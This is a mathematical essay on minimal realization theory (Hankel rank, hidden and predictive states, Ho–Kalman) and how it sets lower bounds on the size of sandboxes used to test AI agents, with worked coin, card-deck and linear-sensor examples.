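# Minimal realization theory as a lower bound on what a sandbox must simulate

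## What a sandbox has to reproduce, and three ways to count its states

Minimal realization theory is the mathematical study of the smallest model that can produce a given behaviour. Given a system's response to every possible sequence of inputs, the task is to find a machine with internal states that responds identically, and to work out how few states such a machine can have. Control engineers developed the theory around 1960, and statisticians studying random sequences encountered much the same problem around that time.

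A recent application is the sandbox, a simulated environment in which developers test an AI agent before they let it act in the real world. Sandbox tests are of little use unless the agent's behaviour carries over to reality, which pushes developers towards detailed simulations that take more computation. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers a simple robot whose sandbox could, in principle, include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. That simulation would be impossible to compute, and most of it would be unnecessary, because it would cover places the robot cannot reach at a resolution that makes no difference to it. The robot interacts with the planet only by sending motor commands and receiving sensor readings. Similarly, the brain in a vat in the philosophers' thought experiment may be unable to tell that its signals come from a computer if they are plausible.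 Rosas and colleagues conclude that an ideal sandbox depends only on the possible actions, the possible observations, and the statistical relation between sequences of actions and sequences of observations.

So the sandbox must contain whatever it takes to reproduce that relation. Turning "whatever it takes" into a number requires some definitions.

### Interfaces and realizations

An *interface* lists, for every length t and every sequence of t actions, the probability of each sequence of t observations. Any reward the agent receives counts as part of the observation. The only restriction is that later actions must not affect earlier observations. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) calls an interface that obeys this restriction causal, and points out that no other kind can exist physically in time.

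The interface contains nothing about the agent, but it fixes the world's contribution to the probability of every run. An agent may choose each action by any rule, possibly random, based on everything it has seen so far. The probability of a complete run is then the product of the probabilities with which the agent picks those actions and the probabilities with which the world returns those observations. The world's part of this product is exactly one entry of the interface. Two worlds with the same interface therefore give any agent the same runs with the same probabilities, so no experiment the agent performs can tell them apart.

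A *realization* is a model with internal states that reproduces a given interface exactly. For a world without actions the standard kind is the *hidden Markov model*. It has a finite set of states, and at each step it emits an observation and jumps to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Outsiders see the observations and never the states. A *transducer* is the same device with an action supplied at each step, on which the probabilities may also depend. (Readers from reinforcement learning will know the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a transducer of a slightly special form.)

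Boyd and colleagues prove that every causal interface has a transducer if its number of states is unlimited. Rosas and colleagues give a construction that always works, in which the state is the entire history so far. This transducer reproduces the interface exactly, but its set of states grows without end. They compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

The number of states needed can depend on whether the transition rule may change with time. Boyd and colleagues require the same rule at every step, while Rosas and colleagues allow it to change. A lamp that alternates between on and off needs two states under a constant rule, but only one if the rule can depend on whether the time is odd or even, because the clock then serves as memory. All the counts below assume a constant rule.

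### A machine with two coins

*Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000) gives a small hidden Markov model that can be pictured as a machine with two coins. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads with probability 1/5. At each step the machine tosses its current coin and displays the result. After tossing the fair coin, it switches to the biased one with probability 3/4. After tossing the biased coin, it always switches back. It starts on the fair coin with probability 2/3.

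The *Hankel matrix* of an interface is a table of its probabilities with one row for each history and one column for each possible future. Each entry is the probability of that history followed by that future (given the actions in both, where there are actions). The table is infinite. For the coin machine its upper-left corner looks like this, where "nothing" stands for the empty sequence:

| History | Future: nothing | Future: heads | Future: tails |
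|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| heads | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| tails | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

The entry 0.275, for instance, is the probability that the first toss gives heads and the next one tails.

The row for "tails" is three sevenths of the sum of the rows for "nothing" and "heads": 3/7 × 1.4 = 0.6, 3/7 × 0.525 = 0.225 and 3/7 × 0.875 = 0.375. The same relation holds for every longer future, so the "tails" row adds no information to the other two. The *rank* of the Hankel matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows, meaning rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is two, and it stays at two however many rows and columns are added.

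### Rank, hidden states and predictive states

The rank stops at two because the machine has two coins. Take any interface that has a transducer with n states. After a history h the transducer is in some state s, and from then on the future depends on s and no longer on h. Hence

P(h, then f) = sum over s of P(h, and the state is now s) × P(f, starting from s).

The Hankel matrix is thus the product of a tall table with n columns and a wide table with n rows. Each row of the matrix is a weighted sum of the wide table's n rows, so at most n rows of the matrix can be linearly independent. For the coin machine, the tall table's row for one toss of heads has the entries 3/20 for the fair coin and 1/4 for the biased one. The fair coin gives tails with probability 1/2 and the biased one with probability 4/5, so the matrix entry for heads followed by tails is 3/20 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 4/5 = 0.275, as in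 the table above.

The *hidden-state count* of an interface is the smallest number of states in any hidden Markov model or transducer of it. The argument shows that the rank cannot exceed this count. Vidyasagar, in *The Realization Problem for Hidden Markov Models*, traces this inequality to the earliest literature on the subject, and Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, prove it for worlds with actions. Their table holds conditional probabilities, so each row is the Hankel row divided by the probability of its history. Dividing a row by a positive number does not change the rank.

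The proof does not use the fact that probabilities are positive, so it also applies to *signed models*. A signed model computes the probability of a sequence as a hidden Markov model does, by multiplying a vector by one matrix per step and adding up the result, but its entries may be negative as long as the final probabilities are correct. Jaeger calls such models observable operator models, Vidyasagar calls them quasi-realizations, and Rosas and colleagues call them generalised transducers. Vidyasagar shows that whenever the rank is finite, there is a signed model of exactly that size, and by the factoring argument just given, no smaller one can exist. The rank is therefore the size of the smallest signed model, while the hidden-state count is the smallest size possible when the entries must be real probabilities. Some processes have finite rank but no finite hidden Markov model.

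The *predictive-state count* starts from histories instead of machines. Put two histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities for all futures under all action sequences, and count the classes. This count is at least as large as the hidden-state count, because the classes themselves can serve as the states of a transducer. To see why, let the same action and the same observation follow two histories from one class. The probability of any further future is now a ratio of two old predictions: the probability of the observation followed by that future, divided by the probability of the observation. Both histories gave the same old predictions, so the two lengthened histories again share a class. A machine can then carry nothing but the name of the current class, draw an observation with the probabilities that belong to it, and look up the next class. Rosas and colleagues prove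 this in general and credit Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield (2015) with the first proof. Altogether:

rank ≤ hidden-state count ≤ predictive-state count.

The coin machine has rank two and two states suffice, so the first two counts agree, but the predictive-state count is infinite. The probability that the next toss gives heads is 0.400 before any toss, 0.3125 after one head, 0.365 after two heads in a row, and 0.330, 0.352 and 0.338 after three, four and five. These values alternate above and below a limit of about 0.343, getting closer each time and never repeating, so each additional head leads to a predictive state that no shorter run of heads reaches. Singh and colleagues point out more generally that a matrix of finite rank may have infinitely many distinct rows.

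A machine with one bit of memory can take infinitely many states to predict. Its memory records which coin it is using, but an outside observer has to estimate the probability of each coin and revise that estimate after every toss. The predictive-state count is the number of states of knowledge a perfect observer can pass through. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) shows that, for processes without actions, no smaller model can predict accurately. The hidden-state count is the number of states needed to generate the observations, which is enough for an operator who only wants to run an agent in a sandbox. The rank is a lower bound on both counts, and working with it takes only ordinary linear algebra.

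### Two ways to run the simulator

The obvious way to run a sandbox is to sample the hidden state. The simulator stores the current state, receives an action, draws an observation and a next state together from its table of probabilities, and overwrites the old state. Storing one of n states takes log₂(n) bits, which is one bit for the coin machine.

Alternatively, the simulator can keep a vector of real numbers instead of choosing a state for the world. As Jaeger describes, it computes the probability of each possible next observation from this vector. It draws one observation with those probabilities, multiplies the vector by the matrix for that observation (and for the action, if there is one), and rescales the result so that its entries sum to one. In Jaeger's worked example, the vector starts at (2/3, 1/3), which gives heads with probability 2/5 and tails with probability 3/5. If the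 simulator draws tails, the vector becomes (7/12, 5/12), and the simulator repeats the process.

The vector and matrices in this cycle can have negative entries. Only the probabilities of the observations must be nonnegative, and in a correct signed model they are. For example, a simulator for the coin machine can ignore the coins and track only p, the probability that the next toss gives heads. It starts at p = 0.4 and draws heads with probability p. After heads, it replaces p by (3/40 + p/8)/p; after tails, by (23/40 − 7p/8)/(1 − p). If the first toss gives tails, the new value is 0.225/0.6 = 0.375, which agrees with the bottom row of the table. Written as a pair of matrices, this simulator is a signed model whose weights include −1 and −7/8. It produces heads and tails with exactly the same statistics as the original machine.

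Rosas and colleagues describe signed models as opaque, with trajectories that cannot be sampled. This is true only of the hidden trajectories. A weight of −7/8 is not the probability of a jump from one state to another, so the simulator cannot sample a path through the states, and an operator who wants to know which hidden event led to an accident has nothing to inspect. The simulator still samples the observations one at a time, and these are all the agent under test receives.

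However, Jaeger warns in *An OOM Tutorial* that signed models estimated from data often assign negative "probabilities" to some sequences, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of matrices has this defect. An exact signed model of a real interface does not have it.

A small rank does not guarantee a small memory either, because the rank counts real numbers, while storing one of n hidden states takes only log2 n bits. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits in which the agent sees only the leftmost bit and can flip it or rotate the ring in either direction. The smallest POMDP has 2^k states, which is also the rank. For k = 20, a simulator that samples the hidden state stores 20 bits, while one that updates a vector stores about a million numbers. If each number takes b bits, the vector saves memory only when b times the rank is less than the base-2 logarithm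 of the hidden-state count. Singh and colleagues add that a nonlinear model of this example needs only k + 1 predictions, so the rank bounds the size of linear models only.

Rounding brings the vector method back under the same bound. A computer with m bits of working memory has at most 2^m configurations. Whatever program it runs, including one that updates a rounded vector, it amounts to a transducer with at most 2^m states, provided that its random numbers come from outside and that any clock it consults counts towards the m bits. If the simulation is exact, 2^m must be at least the hidden-state count, and so at least the rank. Hence

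m ≥ log₂(hidden-state count) ≥ log₂(rank).

A vector method can get below the hidden-state bound only with unlimited precision, or by giving up exactness.

This bound applies to memory, not computing time. A state of a few thousand bits can hold a very large number, and if the next observation is that number's smallest prime factor, computing it could take extremely long.

### Where the question comes from

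David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans were among the first to study how much observations reveal about a hidden process. In *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (1957), they considered a four-state Markov chain whose observer sees 0 in two of the states and 1 in the other two. They showed that, apart from exceptional cases, the probabilities of eight strings of at most four symbols determine the probabilities of all strings, so an observer can never distinguish two such processes that agree on those eight probabilities. A cruder bound holds for every hidden Markov model. Finesso, Grassi and Spreij report in *Approximation of stationary processes by Hidden Markov Models* that, for a model with N states, the probabilities of strings of length up to 2N − 1 are enough to determine the rest.

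The word "realization" comes from control theory, where engineers described the same equipment either by differential equations with internal state variables or by measured responses to inputs. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) showed how to get from the responses to the equations. He called any system that reproduces a given response a realization of it, and called the realization irreducible if its state has the least possible dimension. Informally, he described the state as the least information about the past that suffices to predict its effect on the future. He also showed that the responses determine only the part of a linear system that the inputs can influence and the outputs reveal. The Ho–Kalman algorithm later made constructing realizations routine for linear systems.

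Predictive states came from physics, where James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced them in 1989 in work on measuring the complexity of a time series. In Olbrich's (2007) definition, two infinitely long pasts are equivalent if they have the same distribution over futures. This definition does not include actions. Barnett and Crutchfield added inputs in 2015.

Rosas and colleagues brought these lines of research together in 2025 and applied them to sandboxes. Earlier reinforcement learning research had mostly treated a world model as part of the agent, used to improve its performance. Rosas and colleagues instead treated it as a tool for the operator who tests the agent, and asked how small it can be while still working for every agent. They know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest genuine transducer, and the problem is not fully solved even for hidden Markov models without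 actions.

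## A robot with a deck of cards

Rosas and colleagues illustrate their theory with a robot that handles a deck of cards. At each step the robot sees only whether the top card is red or black, then either moves that card to the bottom of the deck or shuffles the whole deck. The obvious sandbox stores the order of all the cards, but much of that information has no effect on what the robot sees. For example, the robot would never notice if two black cards changed places.

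For their deck of thirteen cards, they estimate that a model with about 13² states can replace the full simulation. The right number for an even mix of colours is about ten times larger. A deck of three cards is enough to show where the estimate goes wrong.

### Three cards by hand

Suppose the deck has one red card, R, and two black ones, B1 and B2, and the robot starts with a freshly shuffled deck. The cards can lie in six orders, written here from top to bottom:

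- R B1 B2 and R B2 B1
- B1 R B2 and B2 R B1
- B1 B2 R and B2 B1 R

The two orders on each line look the same to the robot, now and after any sequence of moves and shuffles. A simulator can therefore store one of three colour patterns: RBB, BRB or BBR. When the robot moves the top card, RBB becomes BBR, BBR becomes BRB, and BRB becomes RBB. When it shuffles, the simulator draws one of the three patterns with probability 1/3 each.

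A transducer needs at least three states here because the Hankel matrix has rank three. If the robot only moves cards, the histories "black, black", "red, black" and "red" each have probability 1/3 and leave the deck in the patterns RBB, BRB and BBR respectively. The futures "red", "black, red" and "black, black, red" each fit exactly one of those patterns. The submatrix with these histories as rows and futures as columns therefore has 1/3 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rows are linearly independent, so the full matrix has rank at least three. The rank cannot exceed the number of hidden states, and three states suffice, so the rank and the minimum number of states are both three.

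The predictive states describe what a perfect observer knows. After a shuffle, all three patterns are equally likely. If the robot then sees a black card and moves it to the bottom, the pattern is RBB or BRB, with equal probability. After any other run of moves, the observer knows the pattern. The table gives the probability of red for the first, second and third cards from the top.

| Colours seen since the last shuffle | Possible patterns now | First card red | Second card red | Third card red |
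|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | RBB, BRB, BBR | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | RBB, BRB | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| black, black | RBB | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red, black | BRB | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red | BBR | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five rows differ, and every longer history gives the same predictions as one of them. For example, "black, red" gives the same predictions as "red". Once the observer knows the pattern, further moves cycle through the last three rows until a shuffle returns the observer to the first row. The predictive-state count is therefore five.

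These five classes can also serve as the states of a simulator. The three-state simulator picks the whole order at the shuffle and then plays it out, whereas the five-state simulator makes each choice only when the robot looks. It draws red with probability 1/3 for the first card and, if that card is black, with probability 1/2 for the second. Everything after that is determined. Both simulators give the robot the same colours with the same probabilities.

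### What merging can and cannot remove

Reducing the six orders to three patterns is an example of *bisimulation*, the standard way to shrink a world model in reinforcement learning. It sorts the states into groups and replaces each group with a single state. Two states may share a group if, for every action, they give each observation with the same probability and go to each group with the same probability. The orders R B1 B2 and R B2 B1 pass this test. Both show a red card. A move turns them into B1 B2 R and B2 B1 R, which also share a group, and a shuffle takes either one to each of the three groups with probability 1/3.

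Rosas and colleagues prove that this kind of merging leaves the interface unchanged. Their formal definition checks the observation and the move separately, which is enough for the cards because, once the order is given, the colour on show doesn't affect what happens next. In general, the test has to check the two together. For example, two states might both show heads or tails with equal probability, but the first goes to state A after heads and state B after tails, while the second does the opposite. Separate checks would find the two states identical, but the states produce different sequences if A and B behave differently.

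The result of merging depends on the starting model. A designer who starts with the physical deck ends with three states. A designer who starts with the model that remembers its entire history merges all histories with equal predictions and ends with the five predictive states, no two of which have the same predictions. Further merging can't shrink either model, and both have exactly the same interface, yet one is larger.

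The five-state model is still redundant in a way that merging cannot detect. In the table, the first row is the average of the last three, and the second is the average of the third and fourth. The same relations hold for all other futures, including those with shuffles, so only three of the five rows are linearly independent. Merging misses this because it only combines states with equal rows, and these five rows are all different.

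Such a dependence must involve at least three states. If two rows were dependent, one would be a multiple of the other. Every row contains the probability of the empty future, which is always 1, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the rows would be equal.

For this deck, the redundancy is easy to remove by hand. Whenever the simulator is about to enter the first state, it can instead enter one of the last three, each with probability 1/3. Whenever it is about to enter the second, it can instead enter the third or the fourth, each with probability 1/2. The first two states are then never used, which leaves the three-state model. This works because the weights 1/3 and 1/2 are positive and can serve as probabilities. It would not work for a dependence with a negative weight, because a probability cannot be negative.

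### Two theorems about the smallest model

Rosas and colleagues use the *canonical dimension* of a transducer to measure the redundancy that merging misses. In a transducer with n states, each sequence of actions and observations gives a list of n numbers, one for each starting state. Each number is the probability of those observations, given those actions, when the transducer starts in that state. The canonical dimension is the largest number of these lists that are linearly independent. It is the rank of the wide table, which holds the futures of each hidden state, in the factorisation of the Hankel matrix.

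With the colour patterns in the order RBB, BRB, BBR, the empty sequence gives the list (1, 1, 1). Seeing red gives (1, 0, 0), and seeing black, making a move and then seeing red gives (0, 1, 0). These three lists are independent, so the dimension is three. The models with six card orders and five predictive states also have dimension three, because all three models have the same interface and their futures depend only on the probabilities of the three patterns. The calculation is always finite, because sequences longer than n − 1 steps never add a new independent list.

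Under their Theorem 1, if a transducer with n states has canonical dimension n, then no transducer with fewer states can generate the same interface. The three-pattern model meets this condition, but the six-order and five-state models don't, because each has a canonical dimension of only three.

However, the theorem as worded needs a second condition. Suppose the robot can now only shuffle. A simulator could store whether the top card is red or black and redraw it at every shuffle. This simulator has two states, with the list (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "black", so the canonical dimension is two and the model is minimal according to the theorem. But one state is enough, because successive colours are now independent and the simulator can show red with probability 1/3 each time without storing the last colour.

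The two states have different futures, but no history gives the observer information about which state comes next, because the odds are 1/3 and 2/3 after every shuffle. A sound test therefore has to look at histories as well as futures. For a transducer with n states, the histories must also produce n linearly independent sets of probabilities over the hidden states. Then the Hankel matrix has rank n, and no smaller model exists. The three-card robot with both actions meets this condition, since it can become certain of each of the three patterns. The theorem also holds as stated if the simulator must be able to start from any of its states on request. In the shuffle-only world, the simulator would need the second state if an operator could demand a red card first.

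When the dimension is less than n, Theorem 2 shows that a linear transformation always turns a signed model into one with fewer states and the same interface. The method collects the lists of future probabilities in a table and applies a singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds mutually perpendicular directions spanning the table. It keeps only the necessary directions and rewrites the states and transition matrices in those coordinates. For the reason just given, a complete reduction also needs a second pass to remove directions that no history can reach.

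For the five-state card model, the method correctly returns three dimensions, but they are not the three colour patterns. Each direction it finds is a list of five numbers, one per state, and the number for the freshly shuffled deck is always the average of the last three. A direction without negative numbers must therefore have a positive number for the fresh deck. Two such directions cannot be perpendicular, because the products of their entries would add up to more than zero. Since the method's directions are perpendicular, at least two of the three mix positive and negative numbers, and the reduced model has negative weights somewhere.

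The negative weights are avoidable here, because using the probabilities of RBB, BRB and BBR as coordinates gives back an ordinary transducer. So the algorithm can output negative numbers even when the world does not require them. Determining whether such coordinates exist for a given world is difficult, and Theorem 2 does not help with this.

A commenter on the forum post that introduced the work raised a related point. The post explained negative weights with a three-sided coin, one of whose sides has a negative "probability". The coin seems fair to an observer who cannot distinguish two of the sides, and unfair to one who cannot distinguish a different pair. The commenter objected that a three-sided coin with ordinary probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 does the same, and asked what the example was for.

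The objection is right about the example as described. Negative weights are necessary only when nonnegative ones can't reproduce both observers' probabilities. Suppose one observer sees the first side with probability 0.5 and another sees the third side with probability 0.6. If the weights of all three sides must add up to 1, the second side must have weight −0.1. Neither observer sees the second side by itself, so neither encounters a negative probability. The reader's coin can imitate some pairs of a fair coin and an unfair one, but not this pair.

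### Thirteen cards

Thirteen cards can be ordered in 13! = 6,227,020,800 ways, or about 6.2 billion. The preprint gives 6 × 10^10, which is about ten times too high. It then argues that only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle are relevant to the next card, and that tracking them takes roughly 13² = 169 states.

The argument holds for the first pass through the deck. If the robot knows how many cards of each colour remain, it knows the probability that the next one is red. But each card goes to the bottom of the deck, so after thirteen moves the cards repeat in the same order. In the three-card deck, the histories "red, black, black" and "black, red, black" both contain one red card and two black ones. The next card is certainly red after the first history and certainly black after the second, but a model that stores only the two totals cannot distinguish them.

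An agent could easily notice the failure. Suppose a designer repairs the counting model by restarting the count after the thirteenth card, as if the deck were fresh. The colours would appear in a new random order on the second pass. With six red and seven black cards, the two orders would match only once in 1,716 runs. Any agent that remembers thirteen colours and moves twenty-six cards without shuffling would almost always find out that it is in a simulation.

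That number, 1,716, is also the correct size of the smallest model for such a deck. The preprint does not give the mix of colours. Thirteen cards of one suit would all have the same colour, and a single state would do, so the six-to-seven split is an assumption, chosen because it is the most even one and gives the largest count. Exchanging red cards among themselves or black cards among themselves makes no visible difference, which leaves

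13! / (6! × 7!) = 6,227,020,800 / (720 × 5,040) = 1,716

colour patterns. The argument for three cards carries over. By moving cards, the robot can come to know any one of these patterns, and each pattern then fits exactly one sequence of the next thirteen colours. The Hankel matrix therefore contains a block of 1,716 independent rows. Neither a transducer nor a signed model can have fewer states than that, and merging the card orders reaches the bound exactly.

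The lower figure is still too low if the transition rule changes with time, as Rosas and colleagues allow. At every step from the thirteenth on, the robot may already know the pattern, which could be any of the 1,716, so the simulator must be able to distinguish all of them at each of those steps.

To count the predictive states, we can follow what the observer knows as the robot moves through a freshly shuffled deck. While the unseen cards include both colours, the next card can be red or black, so the path forks. Once the unseen cards all have the same colour, the observer knows the whole order and the forking stops. The paths have 1,716 ends, one for each pattern the shuffle could produce. A tree in which every fork has two branches has one fewer fork than ends, so this one has 1,715 forks, just as a knockout tournament with 1,716 players needs 1,715 matches.

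Each fork is a separate predictive state. At a fork, the observer knows the colours of all the cards that the robot has moved to the bottom, but not the colour of the card directly above them. The observer's predictions therefore determine how many cards the robot has moved and the order of their colours, and no two forks have both in common. The 1,715 forks and the 1,716 states in which the observer knows the full pattern make 3,431 states in total. For three cards, the same rule gives 2 + 3 = 5, as in the table above.

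Most of the difference between 3,431 and the published estimate comes from the order of the cards already seen. An observer who has counted three red and two black cards might have seen them in any of ten orders, and the order will matter when those cards return to the top.

Counting the red and black cards seen would be correct for a slightly different robot, one that discards each card and gets a new, shuffled deck after the last. Seven possible totals for red and eight for black make 56 pairs. The pair in which the robot has seen every card is equivalent to a fresh deck, so 55 states would be enough. The required model would be about thirty times smaller, although the physical equipment would be nearly the same.

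The discussion under the forum post also touched on the size of the deck. A reader asked whether 13! should be 52!, since a deck has 52 cards. The formulas apply to that case too:

| Deck | Card orders | Hidden-state count (and rank) | Predictive-state count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 2 black | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 red, 7 black | 6,227,020,800 | 1,716 | 3,431 |
| 26 red, 26 black | about 8 × 10^67 | about 5 × 10^14 | about 10^15 |

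For the full deck, the smallest exact model has about 500 trillion states. A state fits in 49 bits, whereas the order of the cards takes 226. The program doesn't have to list the states, only store the colours of the 52 cards and rotate them.

The thirteen-card figures come from the preprint, and the published text may differ. The paper appears in the 2025 proceedings of the Reinforcement Learning Journal, which let authors revise their papers again after the August conference (RLJ, 2025). The error does not affect the general theory. Classes of histories with equal predictions do form a valid transducer, but the two totals do not count those classes.

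### Efficiency and interpretability

Rosas and colleagues conclude from their theorems that no single world model is best for every purpose. Signed models are the smallest, but they are hard to interpret. An operator who wants to know what an agent could have learned is better off with the predictive states. One who wants to trace an accident to its origin needs a model that runs backwards, and the shuffle makes such a model impossible for this deck.

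The number of extra states needed to make a model interpretable varies widely between machines. For the card robot, allowing negative weights saves no states, because the rank equals the number of hidden states. The model that uses colour patterns as its states is therefore as small as any linear model can be, and an operator can still read those patterns at a glance. Switching to predictive states takes the thirteen-card model from 1,716 states to 3,431, or from 11 bits to 12. For any mix of colours, the number of predictive states is one less than twice the number of hidden states, so the switch never adds more than one bit. The two-coin machine, by contrast, has two hidden states and infinitely many predictive ones.

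With that one bit, the operator has a state that depends only on what the robot has seen and done. If the robot acts as if it knew the next card is red while the predictive state still gives red a probability of 1/2, it is either guessing or has a source of information outside the interface. The three-pattern simulator cannot support this check by itself because it stores the true pattern from the shuffle onward, including the part the robot has had no chance to observe.

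The full order of the cards is also useful to the operator, who may want to know which black card was on top when the robot made a mistake. Neither of the smaller models records this, because both merge orders that differ in which black card is on top. The robot doesn't need the 33 bits that store the thirteen-card order, but people outside the sandbox may care about the facts those bits record.

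Even the ranking by size depends on how one measures memory. Rosas and colleagues note that the model with the fewest states may not be the one with the lowest entropy, meaning the average number of bits needed to record its current state when some states are more common than others. If the robot shuffles at every step, the five-state simulator for the three-card deck returns to the "fresh deck" state each time, so its entropy is zero. The three-state simulator draws a new pattern at each shuffle, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For this robot, the model with more states uses less memory on average. But an operator who has to provide for every possible agent can't count on that saving, so the number of states is the safer measure.

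In a later paper, Boyd and colleagues seek interpretability in the structure of the model instead of in the kind of state it uses. They develop algorithms that split one large transducer into smaller connected modules, for designers who need a model that predicts faithfully but can also be analyzed and controlled. They also apply the method to the predictive states of an AI system that performs inference tasks, to help researchers interpret the internal representations of transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models.

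## A linear sensor reading and the Ho–Kalman algorithm

The card robot's world has finitely many states, but most machines that engineers control have a state made of real numbers, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. The natural measure of a simulator's size is then how many numbers it must carry from one step to the next. For linear worlds, this minimum is exactly the rank of the Hankel matrix.

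Suppose an agent pushes on a large machine with a thousand internal variables and reads one sensor. The machine is linear, meaning that a push twice as hard has twice the effect and that the effects of separate pushes add up. It starts at rest, and for now there is no noise. A single push of size 1 produces, k steps later, the reading

h_k = 0.9^(k−1) + 0.5^(k−1),

that is 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854, 0.7186 and so on. Each term comes from a *mode*, a pattern of motion that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Engineers call the whole list the impulse response. Because effects add up, it determines the readings after any sequence of pushes. A push of 1 followed by a push of −1, for example, gives 2, then 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, then 1.06 − 1.4 = −0.34. The impulse response is therefore all there is to this world's interface.

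A transducer with finitely many states cannot reproduce the sensor reading exactly, because pushes of different sizes lead to infinitely many different sequences of later readings. But a state made of two real numbers is enough, and the Ho–Kalman algorithm, from the 1960s, finds the rule for updating them.

### Factor, shift, read off

For a linear world, the Hankel matrix contains readings instead of probabilities. Each column stands for a past push of size 1, and each row stands for a future reading. Each entry is the effect of that column's push on that row's reading. This effect depends only on the delay between the push and the reading, so all entries on a diagonal running from lower left to upper right are equal.

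| | Push 1 step ago | Push 2 steps ago | Push 3 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading now | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| Reading 1 step from now | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |
| Reading 2 steps from now | 1.06 | 0.854 | 0.7186 |

The third row is 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first. Every later row follows from the two above it by the same rule, because 0.9 and 0.5 are the two solutions of x² = 1.4x − 0.45. The first two rows are independent because the determinant of their first two columns, 2 × 1.06 − 1.4 × 1.4 = 0.16, is not zero, so the matrix has rank two.

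De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, surveys the methods that turn such a matrix into a simulator. The best known is the one that B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman published in the mid-1960s. It looks for a model of the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C x(t),

where u is the push, y the reading and x the list of numbers that make up the state. In such a model the reading k steps after a single push of size 1 is C A^(k−1) B. The Hankel matrix is then a product OQ. The columns of Q are B, AB, A²B and so on, which describe what past pushes have done to the present state. The rows of O are C, CA, CA² and so on, which describe what the present state will do to future readings. Ho and Kalman start from the product and recover the factors:

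1. Take a block of the matrix that already has the full rank. Here the top-left block will do, with rows (2, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.06).
2. Factor it into O times Q, with as many columns in O and rows in Q as the rank. Any such factorization works. The easiest choice is to let O be the identity matrix and Q the block itself.
3. Move the block one column to the right, which gives the rows (1.4, 1.06) and (1.06, 0.854). This shifted block describes the same pushes and readings with one more step between them. One more step multiplies the state by A, so the shifted block equals OAQ.
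4. Solve for A, which is the inverse of O times the shifted block times the inverse of Q. Then take B from the first column of Q and C from the first row of O.

The result is a matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (−0.45, 1.4), together with B = (2, 1.4) and C = (1, 0). The simulator stores two numbers, p and q. At each step it shows p to the agent, receives a push u, and replaces p with q + 2u and q with −0.45p + 1.4q + 1.4u, computing both new values from the old p and q.

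From p = q = 0, a push of 1 leads to the pairs (2, 1.4), (1.4, 1.06) and (1.06, 0.854), whose first numbers are the required readings. If the agent follows its push of 1 with a push of −1, the second pair becomes (−0.6, −0.34) and the third (−0.34, −0.206), which again agrees with the sums above. The two stored numbers are the readings that the sensor would show now and one step from now if the agent stopped pushing.

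### Why two numbers are the minimum

The factoring argument that gave a lower bound on the number of hidden states applies here too, so no model can store fewer numbers than the rank. In a linear world the bound is always exact, because Ho and Kalman's construction produces a model whose size equals the rank. According to De Schutter, three groups found this independently: Ho and Kalman, Silverman, and Youla and Tissi. The lecture notes *State-Space Realization* (2008) interpret the rank as the amount of memory about past inputs that future outputs require.

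A different factorization in the second step would have produced different matrices. Suppose two models of minimal size have the factors O, Q and O′, Q′. Both products equal the same Hankel matrix, so the columns of O and O′ span the same space, and O′ = OT for exactly one invertible matrix T. Then Q′ = T⁻¹Q. The shifted matrix equals both OAQ and O′A′Q′, so A′ = T⁻¹AT. The two models therefore store the same information in different coordinates.

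An alternative simulator for this world stores the strength of each mode separately, as m₁ and m₂. It shows m₁ + m₂, multiplies m₁ by 0.9 and m₂ by 0.5, and adds the push to both. The two sets of coordinates are related by p = m₁ + m₂ and q = 0.9m₁ + 0.5m₂. The version in p and q contains the weight −0.45, while this one has no negative weights, but no agent can tell them apart. The sign of a weight here depends only on the choice of coordinates. It becomes a constraint only when the state has to stay nonnegative, as it does for the compartments two sections later.

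### What the agent cannot move or cannot see

Kalman explained how the simulator can have only two internal variables when the machine had a thousand. He called a linear system *controllable* if the inputs can steer its state to any value, and *observable* if the state can be determined from the inputs and outputs.

The classification is easy to see if the machine's modes evolve separately. Suppose a push of size 1 excites mode i with strength b_i, the sensor shows the mode with strength c_i, and the mode shrinks to λ_i times its previous value at each step. The reading k steps after the push is then the sum of b_i c_i λ_i^(k−1) over all modes. A mode contributes nothing if b_i or c_i is zero, which is true of 998 modes in this machine.

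Kalman proved that every linear system divides in this way, even when its variables influence one another. In suitable coordinates, the state has four parts, distinguished by whether the inputs can change them and whether they affect the outputs. The impulse response depends only on the part that the inputs can change and that affects the outputs. A model therefore has the smallest possible size exactly when it is controllable and observable.

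His example is an electrical network with a coil and a capacitor, matched so that the current always equals the applied voltage. From the terminals, the network behaves like a resistor. It has two stores of energy, but the voltage drives only one combination of them and the current reveals only the other. No part of the state is both driven by the voltage and revealed by the current, so a simulator of this network needs no state.

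Kalman noticed that Edward Moore had proved nearly the same result for finite machines without randomness. If the inputs can take a machine from any state to any other, there is a unique smallest machine that no experiment can distinguish from it. Kalman described the two theorems as the same abstract facts in different mathematical settings. The parallel does not hold for random worlds like the deck of cards, where merging equivalent states could leave five states when three were enough.

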